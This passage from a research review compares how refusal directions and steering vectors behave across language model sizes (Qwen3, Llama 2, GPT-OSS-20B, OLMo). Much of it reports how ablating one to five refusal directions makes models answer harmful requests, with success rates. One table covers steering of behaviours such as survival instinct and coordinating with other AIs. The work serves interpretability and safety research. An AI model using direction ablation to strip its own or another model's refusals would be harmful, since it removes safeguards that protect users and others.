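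That is the study's strongest evidence for more than one refusal mechanism, and it comes from a model with only 2 billion parameters. The study compared model sizes only for cones, so it doesn't show whether larger models have more independent directions.

### Counting directions in Qwen3

In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) define the steering dimensionality of a behaviour as the smallest number of dimensions a subspace needs to control that behaviour reliably. This is a better measure of whether refusal spreads across more dimensions. They found it to be one for refusals that come from safety training, although several different directions gave comparable control.

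Winninger (2026) made the comparison across model sizes in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*. His method trains a classifier to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, then finds the directions along which the classifier's output changes fastest. He ablated one, three and five of these directions in four Qwen3 models, which reason in writing before they answer, and in the older Qwen 2.5 7B, which does not. The figures are the shares of harmful requests that each model answered harmfully.

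| Model | Unedited | Difference of means, 1 direction | Winninger's method, 1 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 20% | 80% | 73% | 72% | 94% |
| Qwen3 4B | 2% | 51% | 52% | 83% | 92% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0% | 7% | 20% | 62% | 73% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0% | 6% | 6% | 17% | 19% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1% | 65% | 77% | 75% | 96% |

If the fixed level is half of the requests, one direction is enough at 1.7B and 4B, but three are needed at 8B and more than five at 14B. Winninger takes the sweep to suggest that larger models encode complex behaviours in higher-dimensional subspaces. The four models are also better matched than most, with about the same amount of training text and the same kind of post-training. Four unrelated results would fall into rising or falling order by chance one time in twelve.

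The 8B row of the table shows spreading most clearly, since three directions do what one can't. At 14B, going from one direction to five raises the share by only 13 points. Perhaps twenty directions would be enough, or perhaps the method missed the ones that matter. Winninger also saw the 14B model's score on a general knowledge test drop after the ablations, and could not explain it but thinks it may be a limitation of the method. High dimensionality is therefore only one possible explanation for the weak effect of five directions at 14B.

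The number of directions also depends on the method. When Winninger ran the cone search of Wollschläger and colleagues on Qwen3 8B, five directions reached only 34%. A method that groups harmful requests by topic reached 37%. The model needs more than five directions by either of these methods, but three by Winninger's own. A better method might reduce the number again, so three is only an upper limit on how many the model requires.

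At 1.7B, damage to the model may account for part of the effect. Ablating random directions raised the share of harmful answers from 22% to 45% at that size, but changed nothing at 8B or 14B. The measurements are also noisy, since the two AI judges that graded the answers agreed 84% of the time and all the models ran in a compressed 4-bit form.

Differences in how firmly the models refuse could produce the same pattern even if refusal doesn't spread over more directions. Suppose a small and a large model both refuse when the activation along one direction r exceeds 1, and the researcher's estimate of r has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with r in both models. Ablating the estimate leaves 1 − 0.81 = 19% of the activation along r. If harmful requests produce an activation of 3 in the small model, 0.57 remains and the model answers. If they produce an activation of 10 in the large model, 1.9 remains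 and it still refuses. Ablating a second direction that captures the remainder would then make the large model answer, so refusal would seem to take up two dimensions there, even though both models use one. The unedited Qwen3 models do differ in how firmly they refuse, since the 1.7B model answered a fifth of the harmful requests and the two largest answered none. The estimate of r can also be less accurate in a model with a wider residual stream, because the same number of examples is used to estimate more coordinates.

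Training generation matters at least as much as size in these results. The effect of removing one direction drops from 77% in Qwen 2.5 7B to 20% in Qwen3 8B, though the two models are nearly the same size. That drop is larger than the one between Qwen3 4B and 8B. Arditi and colleagues tested a 72B model from the first Qwen generation, nine times the size of Qwen3 8B, and it answered 78% of harmful requests after they removed one direction.

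The finding that one direction is too few is uncertain even for Qwen3 8B. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) reports results for the same model on 487 harmful requests, counting a response as a refusal if it scored low for harmful content. Ablating a single direction cut refusals from 60% to 7.5% or 8.5%, depending on the version of the direction. These requests must have been easier, because the unedited model refused only 60% of them, whereas it gave no harmful answers in Winninger's test. The two results for this model therefore conflict on whether a single direction is enough, and they differ by as much as the supposed effect of scale.

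### GPT-OSS-20B compared with smaller models

One direction also seems to be enough in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only some of its 20 billion parameters to process each token. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, ablating one direction reduced its refusals from 93.4% to 3.5% or 7.0%, depending on the version. The study's three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters had similarly low refusal rates after the same treatment, between 0.4% and 10.1%.

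Before the ablation, GPT-OSS-20B refused far more often than any of those three, so a model can refuse often and still depend on one direction. Garbled output is unlikely to explain the drop in refusals, since the study counted unfinished replies as refusals and scored the others for harmful content. The results are only a loose comparison of sizes, because the models come from different developers and a mixture-of-experts model uses only part of its parameters at a time.

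Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, measured the geometry at the token where each of four models, GPT-OSS-20B among them, commits to a reply. The measure was the participation ratio, an effective number of dimensions. If v₁, v₂ and so on are the variances of the activations along their principal axes, it is

(v₁ + v₂ + …)² / (v₁² + v₂² + …)

The ratio is 10 if there are ten equal variances and no others, and close to 1 if one variance is much larger than the rest. It was 14.7 for OLMo-3 7B, 8.6 for Qwen 2.5 7B, 10.2 for Llama 3.1 8B and 12.8 for GPT-OSS-20B, so the largest model had the second-highest ratio. Four models from four developers are too few to rule out a trend with size, and the ratio covers all variation at that token, not only the part related to refusal. But the ratios are small compared with the thousands of dimensions in each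 model's stream, so it is doubtful that width limits how many refusal directions a model can have.

Models of nearly equal size can differ a good deal in what their refusals depend on. Reblitz-Richardson took pairs of matching requests, one harmful and one harmless, and copied a subspace for moral content from one request's activations to the other's, increasing the subspace from 1 dimension to 16. In OLMo-3 7B, the share of the full effect on refusal peaked at 0.27 with three dimensions and then stayed between 0.22 and 0.24, while the share for moral judgement kept rising to 0.66. Refusal in this model seems to depend on little more than a single signal for harm. In Llama 3.1 8B, the shares were similar, at 0.85 for refusal and 0.79 for moral judgement.

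Reblitz-Richardson estimates that refusal draws on roughly one dimension in OLMo-3 and roughly eight in Llama. The estimate for GPT-OSS-20B is also about one, but it is based on correlations. Reblitz-Richardson notes that these models differ in family, size, tokenizer and training all at once, and suggests comparing sizes within one family to separate the causes.

### Which refusals a study includes

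Models refuse for many reasons, and the number of refusal directions a study finds depends on how many of those reasons it combines. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 categories of refusal in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. The categories included hate speech, help with crimes, questions too incomplete to answer, tasks beyond the model's abilities, and harmless requests that models wrongly refuse. In Gemma, most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few were almost at right angles. Safety refusals formed one cluster, while refusals over missing information or abilities formed another.

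Adding any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect on the models' refusal rate, which rose for both harmful and harmless requests. The wording of the replies depended on which direction was added. A direction from questions that treat the model as a person produced replies about not being human, and one from incomplete questions produced short expressions of confusion.

Ablation gave less uniform results. Joad and colleagues found that ablating a direction from one category removed 0 to 14% of refusals in Gemma, 14 to 39% in Llama and 1 to 74% in Qwen. A single direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories removed 81%, 70% and 87%, respectively. The single-category results alone would have been good reason to conclude that no single direction controls refusal in these models. As with the steering vectors in the first section, a weak effect may come from the examples used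 to compute the vector.

SAEs help explain how 11 distinct directions can have so much in common. Joad and colleagues adapted the separation score that Ferrando and colleagues had used for known and unknown entities to compare harmful requests that the model refused with harmless ones that it answered. Some latents ranked highly across many categories, forming a shared core, while a longer tail of latents belonged to one or a few categories, such as legal disclaimers or replies stating that the model does not understand. Directions rebuilt from the top refusal latents had average cosine similarities of 0.85 to 0.97 with the originals. The 11 directions therefore appear to be different mixtures of overlapping sets of latents, so their number is weak evidence of how many mechanisms there are.

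All three models have 7 to 9 billion parameters. Joad and colleagues make no claim about models with 70 billion or more, where they think richer or more redundant circuitry might separate directions that act together in these smaller models.

Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, found a similar contrast within Llama 3.1 8B. Ablating one direction reduced refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20%. Mistaken refusals, such as declining to translate a sentence because it mentions violence, had a different average direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.41 to the first at a later layer. This direction also varied with the task, and it took more principal components to explain 80% of the variance in the activations for mistaken refusals. Wang and colleagues likewise found that one dimension was enough to capture safety refusals, but five were not enough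 for refusals in general contexts.

This could distort a comparison of model sizes in the same way as the entity labels in the last section. Many studies compute directions from the requests that the model being studied refuses. If a larger model refuses more kinds of request, perhaps because it detects subtler problems, its examples will be more varied and its refusals will appear to need more dimensions. To avoid this, a study needs to use the same mix of categories at every size and check that each model refuses all of them.

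### How training shapes the geometry

The refusal direction is largely a product of post-training. In OLMo-3, Reblitz-Richardson compared it with the direction for the same contrast in the base model and found a cosine similarity of only 0.155. Random directions with the same pattern of variance as real activations mostly stayed below 0.070, so the base model contains a weak version of the direction and post-training builds most of the rest. If two model sizes were post-trained differently, that is an obvious possible cause of any difference in their refusal geometry.

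In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) showed how this could work in OLMo 2 1B, with the model's size and width of 2,048 held fixed. He hypothesized that if nearly all the refusals a model learns from begin with "I'm sorry", every training example pushes the activations in a similar direction. Under this hypothesis, varied openings push the activations in more directions, which should make the resulting refusal signal harder to remove with one vector.

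He measured concentration with the stable rank, which for a matrix with one row per example is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest of them. It equals 1 if all the rows lie along one direction and rises as they spread out. For the table that records which token opens each refusal, the stable rank is exactly 1/f, where f is the share of the most common opening. It is therefore 1 if all 80 refusals begin with "I" and 8 if eight openings are equally common. The model's layers transform this signal, so the stable rank of the activations may differ, and it was only about 1 to 3 for the model's refusals on several datasets.

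To test the prediction, Labunets fine-tuned versions of the model to refuse the same 40 harmless chemistry questions, with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different openings for the refusals. He compared the versions at the point where each first refused at least 60% of the questions, which controls for the difference in firmness that complicates the Qwen3 results. With more openings, the stable rank of the refusal activations rose and ablating one direction removed fewer refusals. He found the same association in the original model, without further training, by comparing groups of harmful requests that it refused with more or fewer different openings.

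A change in training data alone can therefore reproduce part of the difference Winninger found between model sizes, even in a model with 1 billion parameters. Labunets didn't ablate several directions together, so his results can't distinguish refusal spreading across directions from a general resistance to ablation. The fine-tuning experiment was also small and used one model.

His account doesn't transfer directly to Qwen3 either. Winninger notes that these models begin their reasoning with "Okay" whether or not they go on to refuse, so the first token doesn't vary at any size. Any variety would have to be in the later refusal. A 14B model may imitate its teacher's refusals more fully than a 1.7B model does, and so learn more varied ones from the same data. Researchers could check this by counting the different openings in each model's final answers.

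Labunets also compared the public checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B from successive training stages. The base model hardly refused anything. After supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), it refused nearly all of 60 harmful requests and had a working refusal direction. Ablating that direction had a much larger effect after the next stage, which trained the model on preferences between answers, even though the direction had barely moved and the stable rank was about the same. So the effect of a single direction can change substantially between training stages, even when the model's size is constant and the geometry hardly changes.

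### Separating width, training and size

Comparisons with random directions are the usual control, but the simplest version becomes less demanding as models get wider. Removing k random directions from a stream of width d removes, on average, k/d of the squared length of any given vector. Removing five takes out 0.33% at a width of 1,536 and 0.10% at 5,120. Nearly any direction chosen for a reason will remove more than that, and by a larger margin in the bigger model.

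Reblitz-Richardson used a stricter test, with random directions drawn to match the variance of the real activations. In the 4,096-dimensional stream of OLMo-3, two unrelated directions have a typical cosine of 0.012. Under the matched comparison, a cosine had to exceed 0.41 to count as unusual at the token where the model commits to a reply. The stricter test changed one conclusion about GPT-OSS-20B. As the content of the model's reasoning changed, its reading along the refusal direction moved by about one standard deviation. The reading moved further along about one in five of the matched random directions, so the shift no longer counted as evidence that the refusal direction was involved.

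A matched random control still doesn't show whether a search finds more directions in larger models simply because it has more numbers to adjust. To test this, a researcher could run the same search at every model size for an unrelated behaviour, such as answering in French, with equally varied training examples for every model. If the number of directions for French rises as fast as the number for refusal, the cause is probably width or the search method.

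The effect of training needs a separate comparison. The researcher would start with base models of different sizes from one family and give each the same refusal training in two versions, one where refusals share a single opening and one where they have many, repeating each version with several random seeds. Using the same requests and judge, and comparing models at equal refusal rates, the researcher would count the directions needed to reach a fixed level of coherent answers. The difference between the two versions at a given size would measure the effect of training. If scale has an effect, the count would rise with size within each version, and by more than the count for French.

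## Steering Llama 2 at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters

Most of the refusal studies removed a direction to see what the model would stop doing, whereas contrastive activation addition (CAA) adds one. In the Llama 2 chat models, CAA's effect on refusal shrinks as the models get larger. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, call the paper that reported this the one systematic study of steering across model sizes, though its evidence comes from three models and one behaviour.

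### How CAA makes and applies a vector

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, developed the method on the 7B and 13B chat models. They built their pairs of examples from multiple-choice questions. One refusal question asks how to plagiarise an essay without being caught. Answer A gives tips, and answer B declines to help. Each question becomes two prompts that are identical except for the letter at the end, which picks one answer or the other. The steering vector for layer L is the average difference in the residual stream at that letter, over N questions:

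v_L = (1/N) · Σ [h_L(question, letter that shows the behaviour) − h_L(question, other letter)]

Both prompts contain the same question, so most of what the model encodes about the topic cancels out. Refusal is answer A in some questions and B in others, so the difference between the two letters should largely cancel too. This leaves the difference between having chosen to refuse and having chosen to help. When Panickssery and colleagues let the model continue writing after the letter, it typically justified the answer it had supposedly picked.

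They added a multiple of this vector at the same layer, at every position after the user's prompt. They computed each vector from 290 to 1,000 questions and tested it on 50 others. The score was the average probability the model gave to the answer showing the behaviour. They tried every layer with multipliers of −1 and +1. The effect was strongest around layer 13 of 32 in the 7B model and usually at layer 14 or 15 of 40 in the 13B model.

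Their paper includes scores for seven behaviours at layer 13 in both models. The swing is the score at +1 minus the score at −1.

| Behaviour | 7B at −1 / 0 / +1 | 7B swing | 13B at −1 / 0 / +1 | 13B swing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 0.15 / 0.30 / 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.20 / 0.22 / 0.39 | 0.19 |
| Accepting correction | 0.20 / 0.64 / 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.45 / 0.57 / 0.83 | 0.38 |
| Hallucination | 0.39 / 0.81 / 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.42 / 0.54 / 0.78 | 0.36 |
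| Preferring immediate reward | 0.40 / 0.75 / 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.44 / 0.49 / 0.66 | 0.22 |
| Survival instinct | 0.27 / 0.34 / 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.28 / 0.35 / 0.63 | 0.35 |
| Sycophancy | 0.54 / 0.69 / 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.56 / 0.63 / 0.60 | 0.04 |
| Refusal | 0.42 / 0.74 / 0.89 | 0.47 | 0.56 / 0.78 / 0.86 | 0.30 |

The swing is smaller in the 13B model than in the 7B model for six behaviours and the same for survival instinct. The average falls from 0.44 to 0.26. Steering at layer 13 puts the 13B model at some disadvantage, because its best layer is slightly later. Even so, the drop from 7B to 13B is clearly not limited to refusal.

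### Adding the 70B model

Ali, Xu and colleagues (2024) extended the comparison to 70B in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, a short paper accepted in 2025 by a workshop for new researchers. They used the same refusal questions and computed a vector for every layer. They then added or subtracted the vector at one layer at a time and measured how much this changed the model's tendency to pick the refusing answer. The largest change at any layer, the model's peak effect, was smaller in the larger models.

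Steering had its largest effect at about 0.4 of the model's depth at all three sizes. That figure seems to hold across several model families but not all. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) ran CAA on four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The best layer for refusal was at a depth of 0.42 in Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, but 0.67 in Qwen2.5. A researcher who assumed 0.4 everywhere would have underestimated how well Qwen2.5 can be steered.

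Ali and colleagues also noticed that the best layer for adding the vector and the best layer for subtracting it were two layers apart at 7B, one apart at 13B and the same at 70B. They suggest that larger models may separate their features more finely. The evidence for this is weak because it comes from only three model sizes.

At every size, steering away from refusal had a larger effect than steering towards it. Ali and colleagues attribute this to reinforcement learning from human feedback, the stage of training that rewards answers people prefer. They argue that this training had already pushed the models towards refusing, which left more room to move the other way. The scores from Panickssery and colleagues support a more general explanation. For all seven behaviours in the 7B model, steering had a larger effect away from the answer the model already favoured than towards it. For instance,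 the model rarely chose to coordinate with other AIs, and adding the vector for that behaviour had a much larger effect than subtracting it. The 13B model followed the same pattern for five behaviours, and the two exceptions had starting scores close to 0.5. The asymmetry therefore probably depends more on the model's starting point than on refusal itself.

Limited room on the scale may not be the whole explanation, though. Raj also tested refusal in open-ended answers, which an AI judge scored from 0 to 4. Subtracting the vector lowered the average score from 2.62 to 2.25, but adding it did not raise the average (2.51), even though there was plenty of room to do so.

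### Checking the fitted curve

Ali and colleagues summarise the decline with an exponential curve, in which y is the peak effect and x the number of parameters in billions:

y = 0.081 + 2.4 · e^(−0.42x)

At 7B, the exponent is −0.42 × 7 = −2.94, and e^(−2.94) is about 0.053. Multiplying by 2.4 gives 0.127, and adding 0.081 gives 0.208. The table shows the result for each model and the number of layers left after a point 40% of the way through the model.

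| Model | Layers | Layers after the peak | Exponential term | Fitted peak effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | about 19 | 0.127 | 0.208 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | about 24 | 0.010 | 0.091 |
| Llama 2 70B | 80 | about 48 | less than 0.000001 | 0.081 |

About 92% of the decline in the fitted effect occurs between the 7B and 13B models. From 13B to 70B, the effect drops by only 0.01, although the number of parameters grows more than fivefold. If Ali and colleagues tested on 50 questions, as Panickssery and colleagues did, a difference of 0.01 equals half a question. The results are therefore good evidence that the 7B model is easier to steer than the other two, but almost none that the 70B model is harder to steer than the 13B model.

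The curve also has three adjustable numbers (0.081, 2.4 and −0.42) and only three data points. A curve of this kind can pass through any three points that fall and level off, so the close fit isn't evidence for an exponential over any other shape. A power law with a constant added would fit equally well. Without a fourth model, the formula's predictions can't be tested.

The formula gives strange results outside the measured range. Below about 2.3 billion parameters, it predicts an effect greater than 1, which is impossible for a change in a probability. Above 20 billion, the predicted effect is practically constant, so a model of 400 billion parameters should be as easy to steer as one of 20 billion. Taken literally, the formula contradicts the idea that models keep getting harder to steer as they grow.

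This is a comparison of three models, and a table of the three values would contain the same information. It is not a scaling law in the usual machine learning sense of a formula fitted to many models over a wide range of sizes and used to predict results for models outside the fit.

### Why the effect might shrink

The evidence does not fit well with Ali and colleagues' suspicion that larger models "drown out" the steering vector because more computation takes place after it enters. The effect falls by more than half from 7B to 13B, which adds only about five layers after the one where steering works best, but hardly changes from 13B to 70B, which adds another 24. Results within a single model also count against this explanation. Panickssery and colleagues took the vector from layer 13 and added it at other layers. It worked even better at some earlier layers, where more computation follows,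 and much worse from around layer 17.

The cause may instead be something particular to Llama 2 7B. When Arditi and colleagues ablated the refusal direction without a system prompt, the ablation also had more effect at 7B than at 13B or 70B, while the Qwen models showed no such drop with size. A difference in training could explain the gap between Llama 2 7B and the two larger models as easily as size could.

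A starting score near its ceiling could also make a vector look weak. A model that already refuses 98% of the time can gain only two points from steering towards refusal. Steering away from refusal would also look weaker. Suppose a vector lowers the log-odds of refusing by 1.02, which is roughly what subtracting it did in the 13B model. Starting from a probability of 0.78, this gives 0.56, a drop of 22 points. Starting from 0.98, it gives 0.95, a drop of only 3 points. If the 70B model starts with a much higher probability of refusing, the measured effect would shrink in both directions even if the vector changed the log-odds by the same amount. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) lists a related weakness of CAA, which adds the same vector however much of the behaviour the model already shows.

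However, the ceiling can't explain the drop from 7B to 13B, because the starting scores for refusal were nearly equal, at 0.74 and 0.78. The swing in log-odds still falls by about a third, from 2.4 to 1.6.

Vector length is a more serious problem. Ali and colleagues set each vector's length to the average length of their direction vectors, and Panickssery and colleagues equalised lengths across behaviours. Neither team matched the length to the residual norm. Wu and colleagues warn that without such a correction, steering effects can appear to grow or shrink with model size.

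The trend comes from multiple-choice answers, which may not reflect how a model refuses in ordinary conversation. Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4 rate the 7B model's free-text answers for refusal from 0 to 10. The average ratings were 4.60, 4.62 and 4.62 at multipliers of −1, 0 and +1, even though the same vectors had moved the multiple-choice score from 0.42 to 0.89. A smaller multiple-choice effect at 13B or 70B therefore gives little idea of how steering would affect written refusals.

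A vector could also change the model's preference for a letter instead of its behaviour. Gao, Peng and colleagues built CAA vectors with fixed answer letters and then reassigned the letters (*What Does Activation Steering Control?*, 2026). On their main dataset, the vectors mostly kept promoting the old letters, whatever those letters now meant. This is less of a concern for the Llama 2 results, because the refusing answer didn't always have the same letter and the problem appeared mainly in later layers than the ones that worked best for Llama 2.

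### Steering strength and damage to the output

Ali and colleagues suggested trying longer vectors in larger models while watching for damage. Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025), including Ali, then varied the steering strength in *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*. They applied CAA to Llama 3 8B and 70B at strengths from −10 to +10, for traits including honesty, power-seeking and five personality traits. On questions like those used to make the vectors, positive steering increased the trait at strengths up to about 2 in the 8B model and about 6 in the 70B. The maximum effect was the same in both, and Hao and colleagues describe the 70B curve as a horizontally stretched version of the 8B one.

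This suggests how a larger model could seem harder to steer when it isn't. If the 70B curve is the 8B curve stretched threefold, a strength of 1 at 70B has the same effect as a strength of one third at 8B, which is a third of the effect of full strength where the curve is nearly straight. An experiment with a fixed strength of 1, such as the one on Llama 2, would then find a decline that disappears at higher strengths. The fitted effect for Llama 2 70B is 0.39 times the one for 7B, roughly the third that stretching predicts. But the 8B and 70B curves come from a different generation of models than Llama 2, and gradual stretching would not explain why the effect for Llama 2 13B is already almost as low as for 70B.

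Hao and colleagues also report that larger models are more resistant to damage from steering. They asked each steered model new questions, some open-ended and some requiring a choice, and had an AI judge score the answers for coherence. As steering strength increased, coherence fell much faster in the 8B model than in the 70B model. They attribute this to more robust representations in larger models. A simpler explanation is that the same strength is a smaller push relative to the 70B model's activations. That smaller push would change both the behaviour and the quality of the text less, which would explain both the weaker steering effect and the greater resistance to damage.

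There are reasons to doubt the resistance, though. The judge was Llama 3 70B, so in one of the two cases it scored text from a steered copy of itself, and Hao and colleagues did not check its scores against human ones. The resistance also conflicts with their results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They steered both models at a strength of +2 with vectors made from 1 to 89 examples, and the 70B model did worse relative to its unsteered score at all ten sample sizes. With 89 examples, its score fell by 8.4% while the 8B model's rose by 3.7%. The exact figures are noisy because they used only MMLU's small development set, which has five questions per subject. But if steering simply had a weaker effect on the 70B model, it should not have lowered that model's score more. Steering may leave a large model's prose fluent while making its answers less accurate, which a coherence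 score would not measure.

A fairer comparison would measure how much steering can change each model's behaviour for the same loss in benchmark performance. Raj's procedure does this by choosing the steering strength that has the largest effect while keeping losses on three benchmarks within a fixed limit. In his four models, a limit of one percentage point ruled out any steering in 32 of 56 cases, and a limit of three points ruled it out in only one. Nobody has yet reported the same test on Llama 2 at 7B, 13B and 70B. It would need a broad set of benchmarks, because even the settings Raj chose under the three-point limit lowered accuracy by an average of 10 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that was not among the three benchmarks.

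## Steering Qwen3 and Pythia: how the measurement creates or removes a trend

In the Llama 2 experiments, steering weakened as the models grew, but the researchers did not match the length of their vectors to each model's residual norm. Wu and colleagues used a similarly uncorrected method and found the opposite trend in Qwen3, where steering became more effective at every step from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. When they measured it more carefully, they could no longer detect the increase.

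They point out that nobody in the steering literature had claimed such a rise. A common set of default choices produces it, and they wanted to know why. Their audit covers 17 models from five families, up to 72 billion parameters, but the comparison by size relies on only five Qwen3 base models.

### Where the rise came from

Wu and colleagues steered towards concepts, such as Paris or Einstein, rather than behaviours such as refusal. For Paris, they wrote a few sentences about the city, some of which described it without naming it ("the city where the Eiffel Tower stands"). They averaged the activations on these sentences and subtracted the average on ten neutral sentences to get a direction d. They then added d to the residual stream while the model completed a neutral prompt about a favourite thing.

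In the default version, they multiplied d by the same number in every model, added the result two-thirds of the way through the layers, and recorded the probability of the first token of the target word. Each of these choices can distort a comparison between model sizes.

Across the five Qwen3 models, the length of d ranged from 0.12 to 0.27 of the residual norm and did not consistently rise or fall with model size. The same multiplier therefore gave one model a push more than twice as large, relative to its activations, as another.

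Using a fixed layer is a problem because the steering effect depends sharply on depth, so the chosen layer may suit one model better than another. The first-token readout is also a problem because it doesn't separate an increase specific to one answer from an increase shared by similar answers. If steering raises the probabilities of "Paris" and "Tokyo" from 0.1% to 1% each, the readout records a tenfold increase for "Paris", although the vector has only made the model more likely to name a city. Wu and colleagues replaced this readout with the log-probability of words for Paris minus that of words for Tokyo, which would not change in this example.

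They conclude that correcting any one of the three choices removes the rise. Their test supports this only for the readout. They tested all four combinations of raw or corrected units and a fixed or selected layer and strength, but always with the new readout. None of the four showed a significant trend, although with raw units and a fixed setting, the slope was +0.22 per doubling of model size, with a 95% interval of −0.02 to +0.62, which only just includes zero. They did not try correcting the units or the layer while keeping the first-token readout, so it's unclear whether either correction alone would remove the rise. Raw units are also unlikely to cause a steady rise by themselves, because the relative length of the vectors went up and down as model size increased.

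### Strength as a share of the residual norm

To make the interventions comparable, Wu and colleagues scaled each direction to length 1, written d̂, and multiplied it by a fraction of the residual norm:

h' = h + c·‖h‖·d̂

Here ‖h‖ is the residual norm at the chosen layer and c is the strength, expressed as a fraction of that norm. If the norm is 50 in one model and 200 in another, adding the same vector of length 10 to both gives c = 0.2 in the first and c = 0.05 in the second. With the corrected formula, c = 0.2 gives a vector of length 10 in the first model and 40 in the second.

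Even in these units, the effect rose with c only up to a low or intermediate strength and then fell, because strong steering damages the model's predictions in general. This can happen over a small increase in c. When Wu and colleagues added the Paris direction to Llama 3.1 8B at c = 0.2, a short story about a woman drinking her morning coffee gained a Parisian street and the Eiffel Tower. At c = 0.35, the model just repeated "Parisian".

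The peak came at different strengths in different models, so comparing them at one value of c can still be misleading. If a small model peaks at c = 0.5 and a large one at c = 1, testing both at 0.5 favours the small model, while testing both at 1 favours the large one.

The raw vector d is also a sensible unit of steering strength. It is the average difference in activations between text about Paris and neutral text, so adding it once moves the activations about as far as the topic itself does. In the Qwen3 models, c = 1 moves them 3.7 to 8.3 times as far. Adding d tests how a model responds to a shift of natural size, while setting c tests how it responds to a shift that is a fixed share of its residual norm. A model could rank high on one test and low on the other. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that matching norms does not guarantee an equal functional dose.

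They justify the correction partly by stating that the residual norm grows with model size, but in their Qwen3 measurements it rose and fell. Raw units might therefore exaggerate the effect in large models of one family and understate it in another.

### Choosing the layer and strength on held-out concepts

The best layer and strength vary between models, so Wu and colleagues searched for them separately in each one, trying 15 combinations of three layers and five strengths on 24 concepts. They picked the combination that worked best on three quarters of the concepts and measured its effect on the remaining quarter, then rotated the groups until every concept had been in the test group. If they had used the same concepts for both steps, the best of the 15 combinations would have looked good partly by luck.

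They also checked whether the effect depended on the specific direction. A concept passed if its own direction favoured the target words over the control words, the control concept's direction did the reverse, and random directions did neither. The table shows the share of concepts that passed at a fixed setting and at the selected settings, along with the average effect on the log-probability contrast.

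| Qwen3 model | Pass-rate at two-thirds depth, c = 1 | Pass-rate at selected setting | Average effect at selected setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.50 | 0.71 | +9.4 |
| 1.7B | 0.88 | 1.00 | +17.2 |
| 4B | 0.25 | 0.79 | +6.9 |
| 8B | 0.50 | 0.79 | +13.2 |
| 14B | 0.25 | 0.75 | +13.1 |

At the fixed setting, steering appears to collapse above 1.7B. The pass-rates at that setting seem to come from an earlier set of only eight concepts, so the two columns are not exactly comparable, but the drop from 0.88 to 0.25 still represents five of those concepts. At the selected settings, four of the five models have almost the same pass-rate.

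The average effect had a slope of +0.31 per doubling of model size (95% interval −0.11 to +0.73). The range from 0.6B to 14B spans about four and a half doublings, so the estimated total rise is 1.4, compared with an average effect of about 12. At the top of the interval, the rise would be 3.3, more than a quarter of that average. The data are therefore compatible with no change, a slight fall or a moderate rise.

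Differences between concepts were much larger. In Qwen3 8B, the average effect was +20.4 for objects, +17.4 for people and +14.6 for cities, but only +8.2 for animals and +7.5 for abstract concepts such as freedom. A researcher who used a higher share of abstract concepts for the larger models could easily produce a false decline. Wu and colleagues avoided this by using the same 24 concepts at every size.

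Steering worked best at a depth of about 0.8 in all five models. This was the deepest layer searched, so the best layer could be later. A depth of 0.8 is also twice as deep as the best layer for refusal in Llama 2. A direction for Paris near the end of the network can raise the probability of the word "Paris" with little further computation, whereas refusing a request involves more than preferring a word. The Qwen3 result may not apply to behaviours like refusal.

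### How large a trend could the audit have missed?

Wu and colleagues report no detectable trend, but they stress that this isn't evidence that no trend exists. They estimate that ruling out a slope of 0.3 per doubling would take three to four times as many concepts or models.

Even the interval of −0.11 to +0.73 may be too narrow. It was calculated by resampling the concepts, so it reflects the uncertainty from choosing these 24 but not from having only five models, each from a separate training run. The average effect was 17.2 at 1.7B and 6.9 at 4B, so something other than a smooth effect of size changes the results substantially between models.

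An ordinary regression on the five averages in the table, one per model, gives almost the same slope, +0.30, but a 95% interval of about −3.7 to +4.3. That interval is more relevant to whether larger models in general are easier to steer, and it includes both a steep rise and a steep fall.

The estimate was similarly uncertain in the test of the four combinations, where normalised units and selected settings again gave a slope of +0.31, but with an interval of −2.87 to +4.05. Wu and colleagues attribute the greater width to using three prompts per concept instead of six. Halving the number of prompts should widen an interval by a factor of about 1.4 at most, and this one is eight times as wide. The combination of raw units and a fixed setting also used three prompts, and its interval was narrow. More likely, the search for the best layer and strength became unstable with less data, though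 Wu and colleagues did not test this.

The directions may also be inaccurate. Each one came from only about three to eight sentences, which may be too few for the wider models, and scaling a vector to the right length doesn't correct its direction. Reporting the signal-to-noise ratio from Bhattarai and Alhanai for each model size would help show whether the larger models had worse vectors. If they did, the true slope would be higher than the measured one.

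### From 24 to 72 billion parameters

Wu and colleagues also steered five larger models, and the effect was clearly above zero in all of them. The lowest of the five 95% intervals ran from +2.7 to +7.2. The table lists these models beside smaller ones from the same families.

| Family | Average effect up to 14B | Average effect from 24B |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | +6.9 to +17.2 (five Qwen3 models) | +4.9 (Qwen3 32B), +7.1 (Qwen2.5 72B) |
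| Llama 3 | +11.0 (1B), +13.1 (3B), +11.0 (8B) | +4.5 (70B) |
| Mistral | +7.0 (8B) | +5.5 (24B) |
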